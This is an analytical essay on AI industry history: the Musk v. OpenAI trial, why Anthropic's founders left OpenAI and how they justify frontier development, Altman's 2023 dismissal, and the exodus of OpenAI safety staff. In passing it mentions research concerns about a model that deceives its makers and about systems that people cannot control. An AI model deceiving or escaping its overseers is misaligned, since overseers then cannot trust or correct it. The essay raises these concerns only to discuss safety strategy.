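The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks in spring 2026 and included hours of testimony about Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and one said it had created around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

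On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The law gave him three years to claim breach of charitable trust and two years to claim unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Musk argued that the breach was incomplete, or that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. The jury found that Musk had known of the conduct as early as 2021 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its findings at once and said that substantial evidence supported them.

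The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict form required them to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless presented the verdict as confirmation that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization", in remarks quoted in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, but a finding that claims were filed too late supports neither his statement nor Savitt's.

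Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. He could not do so immediately, because a party must normally wait until the court has decided every claim in a case, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. By mid-August she had not granted the separate judgment and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. On 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still described the appeal only as something Musk had said he would pursue. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer is in a different case, about alleged theft of trade secrets, and the trial set for March 2027 in Texas is in a separate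 antitrust suit by Musk's companies.

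## The 2020 split and the case for founding Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, about six months after its launch. His team there built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that convinced many researchers that AI would improve quickly if companies simply made the models bigger. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and together they started Anthropic.

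### Scaling as safety work

GPT models learn by predicting text. Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, laid the groundwork for them, and Amodei's group made them much larger. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's essay on its strategy, says that some of the group had noticed in the mid-2010s that bigger AI systems were consistently smarter. The computing power used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year. In 2019 members of the group worked out scaling laws to predict these gains, and four of Anthropic's seven co-founders helped write the resulting paper, published in January 2020. The group then led the training of GPT-3, which had more than 173 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and used about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2.

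The founders regard the scaling research as safety work. In a conversation that Anthropic later published, they recalled that it took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. They wanted to forecast AI progress so that other people would take safety seriously. They also hoped that a system trained on human writing would pick up values that people rarely state, at a time when some researchers feared that a powerful AI might not be able to communicate with people at all. Finally, they wanted to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models, which one co-founder called "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the early models were not smart enough for it to work.

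The published record supports part of this account, though the founders gave it years later, while running a company that profited from their decisions, and may remember their motives too kindly. In June 2017, Paul Christiano published the human-feedback method with co-authors including Amodei and Tom Brown, another future co-founder of Anthropic, so their interest in it began well before GPT-2 and the large models that followed. The group was also cautious with GPT-2. After one of them used it to write fake news articles and told Amodei that it might have huge policy implications, OpenAI held back the code for about nine months.

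### Why they left OpenAI

Amodei explained his departure in an onstage interview in July 2023, transcribed in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said that a group within OpenAI believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, almost without limit, and that models would also need alignment because computing power alone would not give them good values. He said the group's members trusted one another and wanted to work together. He did not mention Altman, Brockman or Microsoft in his answer.

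In the conversation that Anthropic published, the founders described leaving as a duty. One said that none of them had wanted to start a company. Another recalled that by 2020, with GPT-3 working, they felt they had to act together soon or reach "the point of no return". One co-founder admitted having been reluctant, because more AI labs might be bad for the world and a nonprofit devoted to safety research seemed better than a company. Everyone in the conversation had an interest in presenting the departure as a matter of principle, so this admission is more credible than the rest because it is awkward for Anthropic.

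Private notes that Amodei kept at OpenAI are better evidence of a safety motive. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz used them in a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, for which they spoke to Altman and more than a hundred people connected to him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was the "merge-and-assist" clause, the Charter's promise to help a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI. Altman agreed, but in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger, according to a passage of the article that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #16*. Tech Brew also reports that Microsoft obtained a veto.

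Using the clause would probably have reduced Amodei's influence, so someone who cared mainly about status would hardly have put it first. But the notes are one man's record of a quarrel, and are as much about Altman's honesty as about the danger of AI.

Keach Hagey's March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, described a more personal conflict. Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, most of whom she did not name.

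According to Hagey, the tension began in 2016 in a San Francisco house that the Amodeis shared with Holden Karnofsky, a funder who was then engaged to Daniela. There, Brockman argued that AI developers should tell the whole American public what was coming. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky thought publicizing the most dramatic expectations might be unwise, and Amodei preferred to inform the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know, and he later saw this disagreement as the core difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

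In 2017 an adviser hired by Amodei suggested that OpenAI could help AI companies and governments coordinate. This gave Brockman the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, to preserve the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered quitting. Both men worried about who would hold AGI, but they disagreed about whether all of these states should have it.

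After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told the two they could fire him. This is one of the better-supported episodes in the story, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all later confirmed the pact to the New Yorker, though Brockman called it informal.

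Other disputes were about credit and authority. Dario Amodei, then research director, kept Brockman off the language-model project. Daniela Amodei, who led it with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. Dario Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions, and he was angry that Altman and Brockman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. In November 2019 Altman wrote to the board that Dario Amodei, whom he was promoting to vice president of research, would receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever.

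A few months later, Hagey reports, Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback. He said another executive had told him this. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having named her as his source, and the Amodeis started shouting at him. Amodei's notes contain a very similar scene. Altman told the New Yorker that he remembered it somewhat differently and had accused the siblings only of "political behavior".

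In late 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman.

The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* finds plenty of support in Hagey's report for the official story about safety, along with slights and power struggles. Safety concerns and power struggles are hard to separate, because someone who expects a lab's leaders to shape the arrival of AGI has a safety reason to care who reports to whom. Amodei's final demand would have given him a way around a chief executive he did not trust, but it would also have raised his own rank. Safety explains his anger over publicity and the Obama meeting less well. Those episodes suggest ordinary ambition and hurt pride, which can easily coexist with a sincere fear of catastrophe.

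In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo about two kinds of AI company. A "market" company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, while a "public-good" company does safety research and addresses the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, and he considered OpenAI a market company.

### The first investors

At least eleven people from OpenAI had joined the new company by June 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Its funding came largely from the AI safety community and its allies. Anthropic (2021) announced a first round of $124 million that May. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Karnofsky, by then Amodei's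 brother-in-law, reportedly advised Moskovitz to invest. Amodei said the company expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term".

Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million in 2022. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, as did Tallinn. FTX provided about $500 million of the total, or 86%, in exchange for non-voting shares. Tallinn later said that, as he understood it, the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a large part in the early strategy. Investors who shared the founders' worries about AI, or who bought non-voting shares, left the founders free to decide how fast to move.

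This independence was expensive to maintain. Vox reported that Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion by July 2023, including about $400 million from Google, and that it wanted up to $5 billion more over two years, according to a leaked pitch to investors. Anthropic said in the pitch that its planned models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

### The argument in six premises

Anthropic's essay and its founders' statements contain a version of the case for taking part that one can set out as follows:

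1. AI that equals people at most intellectual tasks may arrive soon, and others will build it whether or not cautious people help.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe, and a failure could be catastrophic.
3. Much of the necessary safety research requires the most capable models, and researchers need to be inside a company that trains them.
4. A careful lab that succeeds commercially will lead its rivals and governments to be more careful too.
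5. The people running that lab will remain careful under pressure from investors and competitors.
6. The benefits of the lab's research and influence outweigh the harm it does by speeding up AI development.

If all six are true, cautious people should build frontier AI. Anthropic has made a shorter version of this argument, calling its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. The online commenter kouteiheika quoted this version to mock it.

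Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research needs frontier models. The most serious problems, such as a model that deceives its makers, might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles and then learns from the criticism. Researchers also need to know whether methods that work on today's models will still work on larger ones. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to demonstrate the danger on a large model before the world believes it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and former physics professor, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked by being able to do experiments on frontier models".

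These reasons are good, but they do not rule out every alternative. Anthropic itself planned to study deceptive tendencies by training them into small models, which are too weak to do much harm. It also reported early success in working out how small language models function internally. For experiments that do need a large model, a government could require labs to let outside researchers retrain models and inspect their workings. In its essay, Anthropic rejects only ordinary customer access, which allows neither.

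The essay then describes three scenarios for how difficult safety might be. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly sufficient, and Anthropic's work mostly brings the benefits of AI sooner. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more capable than people, and Anthropic's role would be to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm". The company wanted to be useful in all three, but the case for building frontier models is by far the strongest in the intermediate scenario. The world has little need for a special safety lab if safety is easy, and if it is impossible, each new frontier lab brings disaster closer unless its warnings persuade the others to stop. Anthropic also conceded that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed,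 in which case the warning could come too late.

### The race to the top

"Race to the top" is Anthropic's name for how a careful lab is supposed to influence others. In the founders' conversation, Anthropic compared it to the spread of seat belts. If one company adds a safety feature and customers like it, competitors will copy it to keep up. Employees, regulators and customers may all favour the safer company, so a lab that shows it can be both safe and successful puts pressure on the whole industry. The founders thought a lab that stayed out of the competition could not show whether safety and commercial success are compatible.

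Competitors are most likely to copy safety measures that are cheap or that customers want, such as reducing how often a chatbot makes things up. They have much less reason to copy a measure that delays a product by a year. The founders spoke of looking for "win-wins", but the choices that matter most in a dangerous race may be those in which safety and profit conflict.

In *Anthropic*, the designer and researcher Andy Matuschak raised a similar objection to the company's 2023 essay. He found that it did not discuss the incentives acting on the founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. In the essay, Anthropic promised public commitments about when it would hold back, and its Responsible Scaling Policy followed later that year. But in the essay itself, the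 premise that the lab would stay careful rested mostly on the founders' intentions.

The company's first product provides some evidence about those intentions. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it drew worldwide attention. By its own account, Anthropic began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. By holding Claude back, Anthropic probably sacrificed customers and publicity, although nobody knew at the time how popular chatbots would become.

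Some supporters understood this restraint as a lasting policy. By a second-hand account, Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Employees who heard this replied that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment, and that this had only been a general aim in its early years. Critics think Anthropic later did advance the frontier with its models, starting with Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

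### An illustration with invented numbers

Invented figures can illustrate the argument. Suppose AGI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if Anthropic leads its development, and a 30% chance if another lab does. If Anthropic stays out, another lab leads and the risk is 30%. If Anthropic takes part and has a 20% chance of leading, the overall risk is 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 30% = 27%. Taking part therefore lowers the risk by three percentage points.

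Now suppose Anthropic's participation also speeds up the race, so that every lab has less time for safety and the risk rises by four percentage points whoever leads. The overall risk becomes 0.20 × 19% + 0.80 × 34% = 31%, which is higher than if Anthropic had stayed out.

| Scenario | Risk if Anthropic leads | Risk if another lab leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stays out | – | 30% | 30% |
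| It takes part and changes nothing else | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| It takes part and speeds up the race | 19% | 34% | 31% |
| It speeds up the race but also makes rivals safer by three points | 19% | 31% | 28.6% |

The benefit of a safer leader is Anthropic's chance of leading multiplied by its safety advantage, or 0.20 × 15 = 3 points in this example. If taking part adds more than three points of risk whichever lab leads, it does more harm than good unless it has some other benefit. Making rivals safer would be a large benefit, because one of them leads 80% of the time. Lowering their risk by just 1.25 points would bring the total in the third row back to 30%.

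The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the sixth premise, that the good a careful lab does outweighs the harm from a faster race. Anthropic could be twice as safe as its rivals, as in the example, and still make the world more dangerous by entering. Nobody can measure these effects to within a few percentage points. In his 2023 interview with Fortune, Amodei estimated the chance of things going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", a ten-point range, while the gap between 27% and 31% is only four points.

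The example also assumes that somebody will build AGI. If the same people instead stayed out and campaigned against the technology, with a one-in-ten chance of securing a permanent halt, the risk would be 0.90 × 30% = 27%, the same as if they took part without speeding up the race. The case for taking part therefore also depends on how unlikely such a halt is, which Anthropic's founders have discussed much less than the need for frontier models.

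### Recent defences from inside

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In his published reasons for joining, he put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits and wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let any existing company, including Anthropic, build superintelligence with current knowledge. The only justification he considered viable was that somebody else might build it anyway.

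Carlsmith still thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He argued that a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders cannot easily do, such as studying the newest models and sharing the results, or giving governments credible evidence of danger. An AI industry without Anthropic seemed worse to him, but he added that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also thought a safety researcher could do good inside a company that was harmful overall.

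Two of Carlsmith's reservations concern the premise that the lab will stay careful. He was wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost. He also thought a time might come when the company should leave the race unilaterally, and wished he were more confident that it would.

When a reader asked why he was accepting shares in Anthropic, he agreed that they gave him a conflict of interest. He planned to keep them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. His openness makes it hard to accuse him of hiding anything. But he chose the option that paid him well, as we would expect if self-interest had biased a sincere person's judgement.

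Karnofsky, the former sceptic who had funded much of the field, also went to work at Anthropic. In an interview, Rob Wiblin asked him how capable AI would have to become before Anthropic stopped developing AGI and called on others to stop too. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said his answer would depend on more than capability. If a model could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it was malicious, he would stop. If he could not tell whether a powerful model was malicious, he would ask what a pause could achieve. He said that announcing a stop might alarm the world and create support for regulation, or people might laugh at "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race.

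His answer is reasonable for any single decision. But competitors will probably always be ready to continue, so each time the question comes up, a lab that reasons this way can find a good argument against pausing. The premise that others will build AGI anyway is then a reason to stay in the race as well as to enter it.

### The charge that the founders sped up the race

The most serious criticism is that Anthropic's founders helped create the race that they later used to justify their company. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, argued this in 2025 and called them "moderate accelerationists". He wrote that in about three years OpenAI had increased the data for its GPT models 100-fold, the number of parameters 1,000-fold and the computing power 10,000-fold. Amodei's team did much of this work, then published the scaling laws and a description of GPT-3 where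 competitors could read them.

Ellen doubts that somebody else would soon have done the same. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, but its executives were slow to invest heavily in large language models even after GPT-3. They changed course only when ChatGPT appeared. He also thinks that Microsoft might not have invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI without the rapid progress of the GPT models. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

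One defence, which Christiano has made, is that training larger models earlier makes progress more gradual by reducing "hardware overhang", the unused computing power that builds up if chips keep improving while nobody trains large models. With such an overhang, a later discovery could produce a sudden leap in ability, leaving society little time to react. Ellen replies that anybody in a race could use this argument, and that Altman later tried to raise money to make many more chips rather than just using up the existing ones.

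The founders' other defence is that the work was necessary for safety. Anthropic insisted that reinforcement learning from human feedback "really" was safety research, because later techniques such as Constitutional AI built on it. The company also said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" between the risk of accelerating dangerous technology and the risk of doing safety research on models far behind the frontier. But the case depends on how much its founders had sped up AI progress at OpenAI and how much Anthropic would speed it up, and the company estimated neither.

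The criticism is more convincing about the years at OpenAI than about the founding of Anthropic. In 2019 few organisations were trying to build language models on that scale, so one determined team could make a large difference. By 2021 OpenAI had GPT-3, Microsoft's money and a reason to continue without Anthropic's founders. If they had retired instead, the race would probably have gone on, though with one fewer well-funded competitor. Some defenders add that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the people who worry least will build it. These defenders consider that worse than a somewhat faster race.

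Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, has answered the charge. He argues that leading AI founders have no trouble raising money, so AI development would have gone almost as fast without his money. In most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. The more AI companies are worth, the more he can give, and he thinks his donations are needed most if AI progresses quickly. He worried that his investment would signal approval, and discussed it with Yudkowsky at the time. He does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest, though he accepts that the difference may not have appeared yet.

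This is a fairly good defence of his investment, because the founders could probably have replaced his money. It is a much weaker defence of Anthropic, since it assumes the company would have existed anyway. Another drawback is that the policy he considers best for the world makes him richer. He has conceded, however, that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, under which people should, roughly, choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One investor who declines changes little, but if all the investors who feared AI had declined, Anthropic might have found it harder to raise money on terms its founders liked.

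Carlsmith considered the argument that perhaps each lab should act as it wants the others to act, if every lab would be safer with all of them stopped. He objected that some competitors have said they would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's choice is not linked to theirs in the way the argument requires.

Other critics think it is wrong to build something likely to cause human extinction even if a calculation of the consequences favors it, just as it would be wrong to kill one person because an assassin promised to spare another in return. Defenders reply that a rule against killing protects people because nearly everyone follows it, whereas if a single lab stopped, the others would keep racing. The critics doubt that the others would carry on unaffected. They think that if a company worth billions of dollars closed because it feared causing extinction, employees and governments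 everywhere would take the danger more seriously.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist long active in the rationalist community, turned down an opportunity to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or become involved in work that he thought increased existential risk. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Anthropic's value has risen so much since then that his refusal probably cost him a great deal of money.

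## Altman's dismissal in 2023 and the loss of OpenAI's safety staff

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had left the board. People in the AI safety community had long argued that someone cautious should hold power at a frontier lab. Some of them held that power at OpenAI, at least in law, and this was the first time they used it against the company's leader.

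### Who controlled OpenAI

Investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI's capped-profit company, but the nonprofit's board still controlled it. The independent directors owned no shares, and a simple majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

When OpenAI (2019) announced this structure, the board had eight members, three of them employees. One of the five outsiders was Holden Karnofsky, whose seat came with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. He left in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. Three more outsiders left in 2023, and OpenAI did not replace them.

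That left six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Toner, by then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Open Philanthropy had funded Toner's centre, and McCauley had been a trustee of a leading effective altruist charity. D'Angelo had no comparable ties. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the three outside directors needed one of the employees to vote with them.

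Sutskever gave them the fourth vote. In October 2025 he testified for Musk's lawsuit, and the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* is the most detailed first-hand account of the dismissal. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Global News reports that Toner also testified that an approach from Sutskever was a starting point for the decision.

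The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of lying to his executives, undermining them and setting them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo in a self-deleting email, and kept Altman out of the discussions because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear".

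### The five days

In its statement that Friday, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. It gave no examples. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It expected Brockman to stay at the company, but he resigned that evening.

Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", but they did. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could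 imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at that point.

Over the same weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, though news reports at the time said the board had. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, and recalled that Anthropic expressed excitement but also raised practical obstacles, which soon ended the talks. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were much more supportive, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

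A merger had some basis in OpenAI's Charter, which promised to help a like-minded rival. OpenAI had said in 2019 that this could mean merging with one. But Drew, writing in The Information, points out that the deal might have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI, which he had left three years earlier. With the two companies' combined staff and computers, he would have been by far the most powerful person in the field. The deal could be seen as a way to slow the race or as a takeover, depending on whether one trusted Amodei.

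On Sunday, talks about Altman's return broke down. Murati had pushed for his reinstatement, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

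Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed on Altman's return. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer suggested in questioning at the 2026 trial that Altman's conditions included removing the old board and having Nadella approve a new one. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

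The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Some probably signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because everyone around them had signed. Microsoft's offer of jobs also made it easy to leave.

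The prospect of OpenAI's researchers moving to Microsoft also undercut Toner's argument. Closing a dangerous lab might have served the Charter if its work had stopped, but by Monday the researchers seemed likely to continue that work at Microsoft if OpenAI collapsed, without a nonprofit overseeing them.

### Why the directors dismissed him

Many people first assumed that the directors had wanted to slow down AI. Toner's remark, the merger talks and the directors' ties to effective altruism all fit this explanation. But the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and said the firm had found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. The board also said that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The new directors had reasons to want a finding that let the company move on, but the directors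 who dismissed Altman also talk mostly about his honesty.

On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and "in some cases" been "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them of his involvement with OpenAI's startup fund and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes (PYMNTS). Altman could always explain away a single incident, she said, but after years of this "all four of us who fired him" had stopped believing him (Gizmodo).

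The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI released the chatbot as a research preview and did not foresee its success. But Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board had expressed "extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk and has four children with him.

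McCauley's deposition, which the jury saw in May 2026, explains why honesty mattered so much to the board. She believed that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the directors informed. She described "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. She also worried about their oversight of the for-profit company when the stakes for safety were about to rise. On her account, the directors could think Altman's conduct endangered the mission without disagreeing with him about any particular model.

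Altman denied this at the trial. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them, and that Altman said he did not agree.

One disputed episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in November 2023. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what OpenAI's lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought of putting the model before the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, but Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place or whether Altman had opposed it. According to TechYes, Murati testified about what seems to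 be the same model, and said she had found that Altman's and Kwon's accounts differed and had made sure the model was reviewed. Her testimony supports the charge that Altman was unreliable but counts against the charge that he released the model without a safety review.

Personal conflict also played a part. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her. Toner says Altman lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever also believed Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati called her own complaints "completely management related".

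OpenAI's lawyer hinted at a different motive in Sutskever's deposition by asking him about the links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, to Karnofsky, to his wife, Daniela Amodei, and to Anthropic. These links may explain why a merger with Anthropic seemed natural to some directors that weekend, but not why the board dismissed Altman, since Sutskever built the case against him and strongly opposed the merger.

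The best-supported explanation for Altman's dismissal is that the directors no longer believed him. Because they feared AI, they found this intolerable, and the quarrels and departures from the board determined when they acted. Sutskever's testimony is especially credible because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and could only damage its reputation by testifying. It is less useful on particular incidents because much of what he knew came from Murati.

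### Whether a better board would have won

Sutskever later said the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. His memo had suggested people to interview, but he did not recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. He had not checked Murati's claims with the people they concerned, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

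The directors' most damaging mistake was probably to name Murati interim chief executive without securing her support for the dismissal, though she had supplied much of their evidence. She testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and had feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The directors also had no convincing explanation ready for employees, who had to decide within a weekend whom to believe. Toner gave the public her examples six months later, too late to affect the outcome.

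Secrecy explains some of this. If the directors had consulted Microsoft or more of the executives, Altman might have heard of the plan and stopped it. But the directors could have written a detailed account of their reasons without telling anyone else, and could have chosen a successor who agreed with them.

Better preparation would have improved the board's chances, though perhaps not by enough. The employees would still have had valuable shares, and Microsoft would still have wanted to hire them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who does not advance its mission. That right is of little use if nearly all the staff can leave and do the same work elsewhere.

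### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. According to unnamed people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024, OpenAI never gave the team that share and repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors.

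Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which he founded that year. His departure is therefore weaker evidence of protest than many people assumed.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Leike left and moved some of its members to other teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 of them remained by August. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

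These figures are one former employee's count, and he could only guess at the others' reasons. The co-founder John Schulman, one of those who left, said when he moved to Anthropic that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". It had also set up a new safety and security committee.

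OpenAI continued to lose safety staff. Rosie Campbell, who worked on its AGI Readiness team, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company would dissolve the team. OpenAI offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left. The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony places the end of Superalignment at the same time, but Goldman had already reported that team's end in August. Campbell had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

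### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which was one reason former employees had said little in public about why they left. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth.

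Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with such provisions, signed by Altman. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but that would be a management failure at a company that claimed to welcome debate about risk. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises.

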